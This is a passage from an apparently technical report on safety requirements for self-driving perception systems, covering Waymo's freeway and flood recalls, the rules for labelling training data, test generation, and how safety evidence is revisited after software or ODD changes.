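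The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided a week later to recall 3,871 cars. In its first filing, which NHTSA dates to 17 June, Waymo described the remedy only as software improvements and additional operational protocols. The amended version of 2 July is more specific. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned construction zones and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one.

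The change for emergency vehicles may stem from an incident in May. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, mentions a San Francisco couple whose robotaxi sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit.

Waymo started installing the update on 16 June, began to return to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July. The June and July dates for the return may refer to different events, since a company can resume freeway driving before it carries passengers on freeways.

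Waymo's later filing, 26E086, lists the next eight known incidents in closed lanes, which occurred between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The next day, a car tried to get past a police traffic break on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

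Also on 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted by Wilkins. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, and the ban became public on 17 November. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*) that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. On 19 November, it filed two recalls of 4,488 cars each, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic by hand. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

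It is hard to say how well the June update worked. Rivers's account includes no closed-lane incidents between the return in June and 1 October, so the update may have been enough for the closures the cars met over the summer. A later release may then have undone part of it, or the cars may have met kinds of closure that the engineers had not considered. Alternatively, Waymo may have driven few freeway miles that summer. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know which release each car was running and how many closures the fleet had passed correctly.

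### Missing a closure and driving into one anyway

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes the June recall as a repeated failure to recognise closures and construction zones. That fits what happened in Phoenix, but according to Waymo's filing, the Bay Area cars may instead have prioritised avoiding another hazard, which the filing doesn't name.

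The difference determines what engineers have to rewrite. If the car didn't recognise the closure, they need a stricter perception requirement and probably more training data. If it recognised the closure and entered anyway, the missing requirement is about how the planner ranks one hazard against another. (The school bus recall was largely of this second kind.)

Engineers can often tell a perception fault from wrong priorities by replaying the incident in a simulator. They first run it with the car's own perception output, to check that the simulated car enters the closed lane as the real one did. They then correct that output by hand, to give the planner an accurate description of the closure, and run it again. If the car now stays out of the lane, perception was at fault. If it still enters, the priorities are wrong, and perception may be at fault too. An end-to-end system like World4Drive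 may have no separate perception output to correct.

The flood recall is closer to a case in which the car recognized the hazard but responded wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 cars. The car would have passed a test that measured only whether its detector found the water.

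Perception may still have contributed. The output "might be too deep" is uncertain, and a camera can't easily measure the depth of brown water. So the specification also needs numbers for how sure the car must be that it can cross before it continues, and how far from the water it must decide. The road leading to the water is usually wet, so the braking assumption has to change too. At 40 mph, the stopping distance is about 36 m on the dry road in the earlier example and 62 m on the wet one.

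The collision that led to the recall for manual traffic control fits neither description well. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. If so, the car recognised and obeyed the signal but didn't keep obeying it once the officer was out of sight. York's 0.94-second limit for lane markings that disappear is a comparable rule, but an instruction to stop should last much longer, probably until someone cancels it. Waymo finished this update on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

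Zoox recalled its software in July 2026 because its robotaxis "may be confused by smoke" (Campbell, 2026). This could mean several things. Smoke might hide a person from the sensors, which would call for a requirement on missed detections. It might also look like a solid object and cause the car to brake or swerve unnecessarily, which would call for a requirement on false detections. Or the car might identify the smoke correctly but drive towards the fire, which would call for a rule for the planner.

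### What the filings leave out

The companies' internal requirements are not public, so there are at least three possible explanations for the seven cars in the Bay Area. Waymo may have had no requirement for lanes closed by cones on a freeway. It may have had one that the software failed to meet. Or the software may have met a requirement that allowed a small share of errors, which included these seven cars. The specification would have been out of date only in the first case and perhaps the third.

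Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect empty in both the freeway and the flood filings, although it gives two possible explanations elsewhere in the freeway filing. In both filings, it estimates that 100% of the recalled cars have the defect. The cars share their software, so they all have the same fault, but this doesn't mean that every car would drive into every flood.

Shared software may also explain why the incidents were clustered. Five of the six Phoenix entries happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. The filing doesn't identify the sites, but several cars may well have met the same closure and made the same mistake. If so, the seven Bay Area entries are closer to one failed test than to seven separate ones.

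The filings show how closely a defect depends on the ODD. The June recall covers only cars that can drive on freeways without a driver. A car that never drives on a freeway can't enter a freeway construction zone, whatever its software would do there. The flood filing defines the recalled product as the driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". Waymo changed where and when the cars could drive, which made the system a different product for the purposes of the recall.

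### When is a smaller ODD a sound repair?

The main advantage of narrowing the ODD is speed. Waymo restricted all 3,791 cars on the day of the flood incident, four days before its Safety Board decided on a recall. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads where flooding was more likely. After the Bay Area entries, by contrast, it took four weeks to start installing new software. A restriction also carries less risk of the negative flips that come with retraining, because the model stays the same.

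Restricting where the cars drive works best when the company can define the boundary without relying on the component that failed. For example, a map shows which roads are freeways, so the cars can avoid them even if they can't recognise traffic cones. An engineer can also test the rule "no driverless trip uses a freeway" by checking the planned routes.

Keeping the cars on freeways but away from closures is much harder. Road agencies announce many closures in advance, but crews start late, move the cones or close a different lane, and police traffic breaks are unscheduled. The update of 6 November was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. The update may still have reduced the exposure, but it didn't reliably keep the cars out. The later ban on all freeway trips is cruder but much more dependable.

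Weather limits fall in between. Forecasts and rain gauges give useful warning of many floods, and a company can add a margin by closing more roads than necessary. But water may stay on a road for hours after the rain stops, and a burst main can flood a street on a sunny day. In those cases, the restriction works only if the car can tell that it has left its ODD. Smoke is harder still, because a company can suspend service near a wildfire but cannot predict a car fire on the road ahead, and the smoke may impair the sensors meant to detect it.

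A car can't deliberately avoid a construction zone it doesn't recognise, but detecting that something is wrong can be easier than driving through it correctly. The car can slow down without identifying which lanes are closed or where the workers are, and engineers can set a low threshold for triggering the slowdown. Waymo's June remedy seems to follow this logic, because the car slows when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone. Slowing from 65 to 30 mph cuts the dry stopping distance from 85 m to 22 m, which makes the old city requirement for detecting pedestrians roughly adequate again. However, some cars will slow down on an open freeway for no reason, which is dangerous in itself, so engineers must also limit false alarms.

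Even a dependable restriction can move risk elsewhere. A car that can't use the freeway will still take passengers across town, but on surface streets with more junctions and pedestrians. That may be the right choice while a known fault endangers workers, but the manufacturer should factor the extra exposure into its decision.

Interim restrictions can also last a long time. When Waymo filed the flood recall in May, it was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA told the company to describe it in an amended report. Until a remedy is ready, the specification has to record the restriction and the reason for it. Otherwise someone may later widen the weather limits to improve the service without knowing that a flood requirement is still missing.

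Groveman told Associated Press that California's freeway ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Neither account includes a number for "reliably". To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need its cars to encounter about 3,000 independent closures without entering any. Seven cars passing the same row of cones should count as one encounter. At a rate of one in 1,000, a fleet that met 1,000 closures a week could still enter about one a week, so the DMV also has to decide whether that rate is good enough.

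## How are training data and labels specified, and who keeps those rules current?

Before a detector can learn to recognise closed lanes, people have to mark them in thousands of images, and someone has to tell them whether one fallen cone counts as a closure. These instructions settle much of what the written requirements leave open. Kognic's *Annotation Instructions*, a help page for a labelling platform, describes an instruction as a specification of what to label, with guidance on how. It gives the example of a rule that the box around a car should leave out the side mirrors. A detector that learns from such boxes will report cars as slightly narrower than they are, and a test that uses the same labels won't reveal the error.

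Companies also have different rules for labelling people on small vehicles. The labelling company Scale AI has a category for "wheeled pedestrians", which includes people on skateboards, Segways and non-motorised scooters but excludes those on motor scooters. It is unclear whether the category includes someone on an electric scooter. The detection benchmark for nuScenes, a public driving dataset, excludes people on small personal vehicles and people in wheelchairs from its pedestrian class.

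People on small personal vehicles are rare in the data. According to *data card nuScenes*, the dataset has 395 boxes for them, compared with 208,240 for adults and 2,066 for children. Each person gets a new box in every labelled frame, so the 395 boxes show fewer than 395 people. A team could change the rule for these riders with little effect on the overall score, even if the car's behaviour towards scooter riders changed completely.

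### What one changed rule does

In Waymo's public dataset, the boxes on camera images cover only the visible parts of an object. Other projects use boxes that cover the whole object, including an estimate of the hidden part. A manufacturer might switch from the first rule to the second.

A pedestrian stands 20 m away behind a parked car that hides the lower half of their body, up to a height of 0.85 m. The camera is 1.5 m above a flat road, and the software estimates distance by assuming that the bottom edge of each box touches the road. With a full-body box, it gets 20 m. With a visible-part box, the bottom edge is too high, and the estimate becomes

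$$20 \times \frac{1.5}{1.5 - 0.85} \approx 46 \text{ m}$$

Lidar or radar could correct this error, but a car that relied on the camera might brake far too late. If the team relabels only half of the training images, the model may learn to put the bottom edge about midway between the positions set by the two rules. The resulting distance estimate, 28 m, matches neither rule.

The switch also changes what old test scores mean. Suppose the test set has 1,000 pedestrians, including 100 who are more than half hidden. A detection counts as correct if its box and the label overlap by at least half of their combined area. The old model, scored under its own rule, finds 850 of the 900 more visible pedestrians and 80 of the 100 hidden ones. The new model finds 860 and 70, respectively.

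| Recall | Visible-part labels | Full-body labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 93% | 85% |
| New model | 86% | 93% |

Relabelling the test set lowers the old model's recall from 93% to 85%, although neither the model nor the images have changed. If the specification requires 90% recall, last year's approved release now fails. The new model misses ten more of the half-hidden people, who were the reason for the new rule, but a team that compares each model's score under its own rule sees 93% both times and may conclude that nothing has changed.

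The simplest protection is to draw both boxes in the test set, so testers can score any release under either rule. Some requirements need the full-body box anyway. For example, AMLAS's 10% limit on oversized boxes refers to the whole pedestrian, so it makes little sense with labels that stop at the waist.

### Who writes the rules

The main study of how companies manage these rules is *RE for AI in Practice*. Between September 2024 and February 2025, its researchers held 19 interviews, most of them two hours long, at six companies and four research organisations in two European countries and the UK. The companies included a car maker, its suppliers and a labelling firm. (The paper counts 20 participants, but its table lists 19.)

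The most common complaint, in 16 of the 19 interviews, was about edge cases, such as whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. Guidelines can't be short and also cover every such case. Many images are also ambiguous no matter how carefully someone words the rule. Rules also change mid-project, often before anyone has updated the documents or trained the annotators, and teams and suppliers then apply them inconsistently.

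The fifth problem is a lack of money, time and good tools. Labelling is poorly paid, so companies rely on non-specialists and often have to train new ones. One team cut its manual checks from 10% of the labels to 5%. An interviewee said that fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly in the first place, and another said that version conflicts had destroyed 15% of a team's 3D annotations.

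Safety specialists and perception engineers usually write the rules, but others also change them. In interviews for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), an expert at a labelling company says that it frequently revises its clients' guidelines to make them more efficient, and that nobody should have to read 140 pages to understand them. Another interviewee says that a car maker's instructions may be incomplete or altered by the time they reach the annotators. A third describes teams that pass on details in meetings, where people easily forget them. The annotators may therefore follow a different version of a rule from the car maker's.

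Saeeda and colleagues sort the resulting errors into 18 types, from missing attributes to misaligned sensors. They got from 64 codes to 18 by dropping every code that came up three times or fewer, which is a reasonable way to find common errors but could discard a rare but dangerous one. Their table of interviewees matches the one in the requirements study, so the two papers are best read as one body of evidence.

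The requirements study gives rule changes only moderate priority, below edge cases and ambiguity, because a delay in handling them is less likely to be catastrophic. This priority seems too low for a system that its developers retrain often. New edge cases are one of the main reasons the rules change, so a team that is slow to update its rules will also be slow to cover new edge cases.

The paper's recommendations cover legal and ethical compliance, better guidelines, and quality assurance. The most useful ones for later releases are to log every change to the rules, tell annotators about it promptly, and record which version of the rules each batch of labels followed. One interviewee could not trace which version of the annotations had caused a problem. The paper describes version-controlled guidelines as current practice but also lists missing version control as a cause of inconsistency,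 so companies probably differ. The researchers did not test whether their recommendations reduce errors.

### A card for pedestrians and riders

Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, turn several of these recommendations into two documents. One is a negotiation card, which the company developing the perception system and the labelling company fill in together before work starts. In the paper's example, an emergency braking system for dense cities must distinguish pedestrians from riders because riders move faster.

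| Field of the card | Shortened entry |
|---|---|
| System and model objectives | Missing any road user within 50 m is a safety failure |
| Operational context and representation plan | City centres; at least 10% wheelchair users, 15% e-scooter users, 5% children and 5% people more than half hidden |
| Ethical and legal constraints | Blur faces and number plates before annotators see the images |
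| Tooling, taxonomy and hand-off | A pedestrian is on foot, even if pushing a scooter; a rider is on a bike, e-scooter or skateboard; a wheelchair user is a rider with an extra label |
| Quality assurance and feedback | Recall above 99%; precision above 95% in telling pedestrians from riders; weekly audit of 10% |
| Guideline governance | The data team lead owns the rules; every batch records their version |

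The second document is a template for individual rules, which can be standard cases, edge cases or exceptions. Here it is for the half-hidden pedestrian, with an illustrative ID, card link and picture.

| Field of the template | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID and type | Occlusion-1, edge case |
| Link to the card | Representation plan: people more than half hidden |
| Stimulus | Part of a pedestrian, such as the lower half, is out of sight |
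| Context | Urban environment |
| Response | Draw a box around the full estimated body, including where the feet should be on the ground |
| Rationale | Path prediction needs the point where the person touches the ground |
| Acceptance criterion | Overlap of 0.95 with the true box |
| Visual example | A person behind a parked car, with the correct box |

The rationale is probably the most useful field for a later engineer. If a new release estimates position from lidar, the engineer can see that the reason for the rule may no longer apply. The acceptance criterion, one of the template's own examples, doesn't work well here because annotators can't see the feet and have to guess the person's height. If one assumes 1.60 m and another 1.75 m, their boxes overlap by only 0.91, although both guesses are sensible.

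Under a companion rule, annotators ignore a person who appears in a shop window but not in the 3D sensor data, so that the car doesn't learn to brake for reflections.

Peng and colleagues evaluated DARS by judging which of the 18 error types and their 44 root causes its documents address. The card addresses 29 causes and the template 18, with some overlap, and together they address at least one cause of each error type. The card's higher count fits the interviews, in which many problems came from poor agreement between companies. But no annotator used DARS in this evaluation, and Saeeda helped write both the proposal and the list of errors. A better test would give two groups of annotators the same images, one with DARS and one with an ordinary guideline, and compare their mistakes.

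### What a larger ODD leaves out of the data

The percentages in the card are coverage requirements, which set a minimum amount of data for particular conditions. Setting them one at a time can leave combinations of conditions uncovered. A dataset can be 5% children and 5% people who are more than half hidden without containing any children who are more than half hidden. If the two conditions were independent, 10,000 road users would include about 25 such children. A team that worries about children stepping out from between parked cars should set a separate minimum for children who are more than half hidden.

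A coverage requirement for the whole ODD sets a minimum for every combination of attributes that matters, in both the training data and the test data. When the city ODD from the earlier example grows to include freeways, the number of minimums rises from six to 18. But a team can count only what the dataset's schema records. If each frame has fields for weather and lighting but not for road type or roadworks, 50,000 new freeway frames would all be counted in the six existing groups for weather and lighting. The coverage figures would rise, but the team couldn't tell how many of the frames show a closed lane.

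Missing classes cause similar problems. One interviewee in the error study had used a taxonomy from the US that didn't include trams. In a city with trams, annotators would have to label them as something else, such as buses, or leave them unlabelled. If they left them unlabelled, the detector would learn to treat trams as background.

After a missing field or class is added to the schema, the old frames still need a value for it. If the database fills the gaps with "no roadworks", every old frame that shows roadworks will be mislabelled. The default should be "not checked" until someone has reviewed the frame.

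Labelling rules can also keep new conditions out of the dataset. In the DARS example, the system is for cities, so annotators must flag any frame that shows a pedestrian on a rural road or highway, and the delivered data must not contain such frames. This rule is sensible for the first release, but if the company later allows the cars onto freeways and nobody changes it, annotators will keep removing the images that the new detector needs.

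### From a written requirement to test images

When real images of a condition are scarce, engineers can generate some. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, start from requirements with an if-then form. One of them, based on Virginia's traffic law, is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the learned component shall not accelerate. The "if" part is the precondition, and the rest is the postcondition. The method has three steps:

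1. Software labels each training image with terms from a fixed glossary, such as "in the same lane". For driving, it works these out from a graph of the objects in a simulated scene and their positions.
2. The researchers select the images that meet the precondition and use them to fine-tune an image generator. This takes about 80 minutes per driving requirement on one graphics processor.
3. The generator makes 1,000 new images, the model under test processes each one, and a program checks whether the model breaks the postcondition.

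The researchers applied this to 19 requirements for handwritten digits, faces and simulated driving, and the tests produced failures for 17 of them. But a failure means little if the image doesn't meet the requirement's precondition.

To check whether the images met their preconditions, Mozumder and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each glossary term. By this measure, 91.9% of the generated images did, but only 82.3% of the driving images. The lowest figure, 65%, was for images that should show the car in the leftmost lane and outside an intersection. But the classifiers make mistakes too, and when the researchers looked at a few of these images that the classifiers had rejected, nearly all seemed to be correct.

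They also inspected 30 failing images in each of the ten cases with the most failures. One of the driving requirements was to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres. All 30 of its images had a vehicle closer than that, so the precondition wasn't met and the model was right not to accelerate. The paper gives a false positive rate of 11.3% for this requirement, measured as a share of all the generated tests. As a share of the failures, the sample suggests the rate is close to 100%.

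This is likely to happen whenever the model is good. Suppose 920 of 1,000 images meet the precondition, and the model fails on nine of them. If it also appears to fail on the other 80, then 80 of the 89 reported failures, or about 90%, are false alarms. People therefore have to look at the failing images, even when the average match is high.

The researchers largely removed these false alarms by fine-tuning the generator again without images of a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead. Only one test in 1,000 then failed, and that image didn't meet the precondition either. But the requirement allows a vehicle 20 metres ahead, and the new tests may rarely include one.

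In another case, the failures suggested a problem with the requirement itself. The car was required to slow down whenever a red or yellow light controlled its lane, but the model often didn't when the light was far away. The paper suggests that a developer might add "within 25 metres", but that distance needs a better basis than the model's current behaviour. On a wet road, the car in the earlier braking example needs 37 metres to stop from 30 mph, so the revised requirement would let it start braking too late.

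Because the generator learns from the existing dataset, it also tends to reproduce that dataset's gaps. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) tries to get around this by taking images that the model already handles correctly and changing something the requirement doesn't mention, such as the colour of the car in front. With a green car, the model broke the rule against accelerating in 39.7% of tests. Engineers list the features to vary but can leave the list open, and a second model then compares the images and adds differences that nobody listed, such as the colour teal.

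On average, 93.4% of the edited images still met their preconditions, according to automatic checks. After edits to whole backgrounds, the model passed only 9.7% of tests of a rule against steering left from the leftmost lane. These results are harder to interpret because the model had learned to drive from simulator images, so some of the failures may come from how the edited images look rather than from anything a car would meet on the road.

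### When does anyone revise a rule?

DARS has the most complete versioning among these methods. Each batch of labels records which versions of the card and the rules it followed, and a major new version requires every annotator to retrain. However, the proposal doesn't specify what should happen to images labelled under the old version. That decision determines whether the next model learns one rule for the half-hidden pedestrians or a mixture of two.

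Revisions to the labelling rules come mainly from ambiguous frames that annotators flag and engineers discuss with the labelling company every week. This helps fix unclear rules, but not clear rules that are outdated, such as one that groups electric scooters with pedestrians, because annotators can apply them without hesitation. Counting how often annotators flag exceptions could help. If flagged frames of people on highways rise from a few a week to several hundred, the vehicle developer may have expanded its operational design domain without telling the labelling team.

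The two image-generation methods can reveal that a requirement or a list of conditions is incomplete, but someone has to review the results and decide what to change. Neither includes a procedure for versioning the glossary or the feature list. If the team redefines "in the same lane", it has to relabel the images and fine-tune a new generator for every requirement that uses the term.

The DARS card at least names an owner, the data team lead, who must approve every change. The owner also needs to hear about changes made elsewhere in the company. A practical rule would bar anyone from adding an ODD attribute, an object class or a labelling supplier until the owner has confirmed or revised the affected instructions. When a definition changes, the test set is the best place to start relabelling, because it is usually much smaller than the training set and is used to decide whether the next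 release passes.

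## Which requirements and evidence must be revisited after a change?

When a model, a labelling rule or an ODD changes, the simplest response would be to test everything again. A company can rerun its simulations and image tests for every release, but it can't repeat enough road driving to check the strictest limits. In the York lane-centring case, perception may break its limit on position errors at most $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$ times per hour. If such failures arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is low enough, the company has to drive without a failure until that chance falls to 5%:

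$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{4.7 \times 10^{-9}} \approx 6.4 \times 10^{8} \text{ hours}$$

With 4,000 vehicles driving day and night, this takes about 18 years. A single failure along the way would raise it to about 29.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, the fleet encounters the ODD's mix of conditions, someone notices every failure, and the software never changes. The last assumption is the least realistic. If the company releases new software every two weeks, those 4,000 vehicles collect about 1.3 million hours per release. That is enough to show only that the failure rate is below $2.2 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, a bound about 475 times too high.

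Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* estimates that demonstrating safety in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. It concludes that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety. The safety case for a new release therefore rests mostly on tests of its parts and on older evidence that still applies.

### When does old driving still count?

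The usual statistics don't allow evidence from the old version to count toward the new one, because they assume that the failure probability is the same in the old data and in future driving. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) show that such evidence can count if there is "unconditional improvement", meaning that an assessor has confidence $\phi$ that the new version is no less safe than the old one, however safe the old one was. For example, if a car gains an independent monitor with authority to brake, and the monitor works as intended, the new car can fail only where the old one would have failed too.

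Suppose the old version has a very long record without failures, and the new one has completed $n$ trips without a failure. The confidence that the new version fails on at most a share $p$ of trips is then at least

$$c = \frac{\phi(1-\varepsilon)^{n}}{\phi(1-\varepsilon)^{n} + (1-\phi)(1-p)^{n}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a stricter failure probability that the assessor already thinks the car probably meets. With no new trips, $c$ equals $\phi$, so even ten million old trips can't make up for doubts about the change itself. With $\phi = 0.9$, $p$ = 1 in 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ = 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 830 new trips to reach 95% confidence. Without the old record, an assessor who starts out 80% sure of the stricter limit would need about 1,730.

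Retraining fits this condition poorly because negative flips rule out the argument that a retrained model's failures are a subset of the old model's. An assessor could still estimate $\phi$ from how often earlier rounds of retraining made the car less safe, but few companies can have a long enough history to support a high value.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) use a weaker condition for a car whose software stays the same when the season changes from winter to summer. The assessor only has to be 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous overall than winter. They estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones.

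That saving is modest, and the reported confidence still looks too high. They give a worst case of about 0.899 after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, but some starting beliefs that meet all their conditions give only 0.847. These beliefs include a 10% chance that the car never fails in winter but fails slightly more than once in 1,000 summer scenarios. Winter scenarios without a failure make that possibility more likely, so the confidence drops to 0.755 after 10,000 of them. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues had already found this effect in 2022 and introduced unconditional improvement to remove it.

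Old driving data also has to be detailed enough to reuse. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that logs which record a failure but not its type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. In their example, they define the driving being assessed by software version as well as by road, light and weather. A company that doesn't log the version can't later tell which trips still count as evidence.

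### Following the links

Change impact analysis means working out which requirements, tests and arguments a change may have invalidated. Engineers can do it on a trace graph, in which each arrow points from an item to something that relies on it. For lane centring, one path might run from the hazard of leaving the lane to the 0.66 m limit, then to the recall limit, then to a test of model version 12, and finally to a claim in the safety case. The lane width in the ODD, the training dataset and the test set join this path from the side. After a change, the analysis goes roughly like this:

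1. Mark the item that changed.
2. Follow the arrows and mark everything they lead to as suspect.
3. Starting nearest the change, check each suspect item, then recalculate it or rerun the test.
4. If an item turns out to be unaffected, clear it, along with anything that was suspect only because of it.

The last step keeps the work manageable, because almost every item in a well-connected graph is suspect at first. A missing arrow is more dangerous than an unnecessary one, because the item it should have led to is never flagged for review.

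The York case study has a table that could form the middle of such a graph. It links requirements from the vehicle down to the trained model and cites the paragraph that justifies each link. But Shahbeigi and colleagues link their two perception requirements as a group to all four detector requirements. A change to the 0.94-second limit would therefore make all four suspect, although only the limit of 94 frames clearly depends on it. The table also stops at the limits on the model, so a manufacturer would have to add the datasets, model versions, tests and safety case claims.

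Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, automate part of the search for evidence to revisit, using driverless factory vehicles as their case. They turn each piece of evidence into a formula or a measurement and tag it. For example, their safety case treats a false detection as harmless because the vehicle only stops, and whatever is behind it keeps its braking distance. This formula has tags such as "rear-agent" and "braking distance". If the factory brings in faster vehicles, an engineer can search for those tags, and software can evaluate the formula with the new speeds.

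Cheng and colleagues sort changes by how much work follows. In the easiest case, all the evidence remains valid and an engineer only updates the stored numbers. In a harder one, some evidence fails but the team can restore it, perhaps by collecting more data. In the hardest, the team has to restructure the argument because it no longer fits the system. The prototype shows that the idea can work, but they didn't measure how many affected items a search misses. A search can also only find evidence that someone has tagged well.

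### Three changes to the lane-centring car

The table applies this to three changes for the York car. The first retrains the detector with the same data rules and camera. The second replaces the 100-frames-per-second camera with one that runs at 30. The third allows the unchanged car onto rural roads with lanes 3.3 m wide.

| Item | New weights only | Camera at 30 frames per second | Rural roads |
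|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and $10^{-8}$ per hour | Stands | Stands | Redo |
| Position error of 0.66 m | Stands | Stands | Recalculate |
| 143 frames (1.43 s) | Stands | Becomes 42 | Recalculate |
| Extrapolation for 0.94 s | Stands | Stands | Recheck on bends |
| 94 frames without a detection | Stands | Becomes 28 | Follows the time limit |
| Growth factor of 1.05 | Measure again | Convert and measure again | Measure again |
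| Limits on accuracy, recall and precision | Review | Recalculate | Recalculate |
| Test data | Stands | Collect from the new camera | Add rural roads |
| Detector test results | Rerun | Rerun | Keep for motorways, add rural roads |
| Tests of the tracker and controller with the detector | Rerun | Rerun | Add rural roads |

New weights leave most requirements unchanged but invalidate nearly all the test results. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for some regression testing after retraining, to show that the new version performs as well as the old one. That is too weak if it refers to average performance, because negative flips can occur even when the average stays the same or improves. The tracker's test results, in the last row, are easy to overlook because the tracker itself hasn't changed. But they were obtained with the old detector's errors, and the tracker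 may handle the new detector's errors less well.

With the new camera, converting the frame counts isn't enough. Suppose an engineer changes 143 frames to 42 in the paper's formula for accuracy and leaves the rest alone. The highest allowed error rate per frame rises from 0.027 to 0.22, and the required accuracy falls from 0.973 to 0.78. But the growth factor of 1.05 is also per frame, and each frame now lasts more than three times as long. The equivalent factor is

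$$1.05^{100/30} \approx 1.18$$

With this factor, the highest allowed error rate is about 0.021 and the required accuracy is 0.978. If a graph connected the frame rate to the 143 but not to the 1.05, the resulting limit would therefore permit about ten times too many errors. The limit on the share of frames without a detection also falls from 0.798 to 0.47, so the engineer must recalculate recall and precision.

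The rural road affects the chain starting with York's vehicle-level requirement, which applies only "on a motorway". The analysis also leaves out overtaking. On a rural road, a car that leaves its lane may meet oncoming traffic, and a car centred in its lane has 0.75 m to spare on each side instead of 0.95 m. If the engineers keep the same 0.29 m allowance for bends and other effects, the limit on position error falls from 0.66 m to 0.46 m, and sharper bends would probably reduce it further.

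Some rural roads have no lane markings. The detector's requirement applies only when markings are visible, so the detector can meet it on such a road even when the car cannot locate its lane. The relevant limit there is the 0.94 seconds of extrapolation, and someone has to decide what the car does when that time runs out.

Under York's method, the engineers would add a POD for these roads and recheck the attributes they had recorded as irrelevant, since the quality of the road edge may matter more where it is unpainted. The company would probably also retrain the detector on rural images, so the first column of the table would apply as well as the third.

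### A safety case that expects the model to change

Another way to limit the work is to build the safety case so that retraining affects only a few claims. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) designed a template for such a safety case, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), which connects claims about crashes to claims about errors in single frames.

At the top is a limit on the probability of a crash caused by a perception error. Engineers divide it among driving situations in which particular sequences of errors are dangerous. For each situation, they multiply three numbers:

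$$\text{risk} = \text{exposure} \times \text{rate of dangerous error sequences} \times \text{chance that these cause a crash}$$

Salay and colleagues then split the middle number by conditions that make perception harder, such as crowds or rain, and calculate it from single-frame error rates. They derive the claims from the perception task, for instance "find the cars around this one". Only the single-frame error rates depend directly on the model, so after retraining, a tester measures them again on the same test data and software recalculates the numbers that depend on them.

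Their worked example is a lidar detector in a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. From physics and simulation, they find that an interruption in braking must last at least 0.48 seconds to cause a crash, which is five frames at 10 frames per second. The tracker keeps an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so the detector has to miss the stopped car at least 14 times during the approach, which lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent and each has probability $p$, the chance of this is

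$$\sum_{l=14}^{55} \binom{55}{l} p^{l}(1-p)^{55-l}$$

In ordinary scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames. To allow for sampling error, Salay and colleagues use an upper bound of 6.7%, which gives a probability of $1.15 \times 10^{-5}$ per approach. In crowded scenes, the detector missed the car in only 4.5% of frames, but there were just 67 frames, so the upper bound rises to 11% and the probability to $2.06 \times 10^{-3}$. Although crowded scenes are rare, they account for almost 90% of the final risk figure. The easiest way to lower that figure is therefore to test the detector on more frames of crowded scenes, rather than to improve it.

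The final estimated crash rate is $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ per frame, or roughly one crash every 125 hours. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes a stopped car at every junction and counts every sequence of 14 misses as a crash. It illustrates the method but is far from good enough to support a real safety case.

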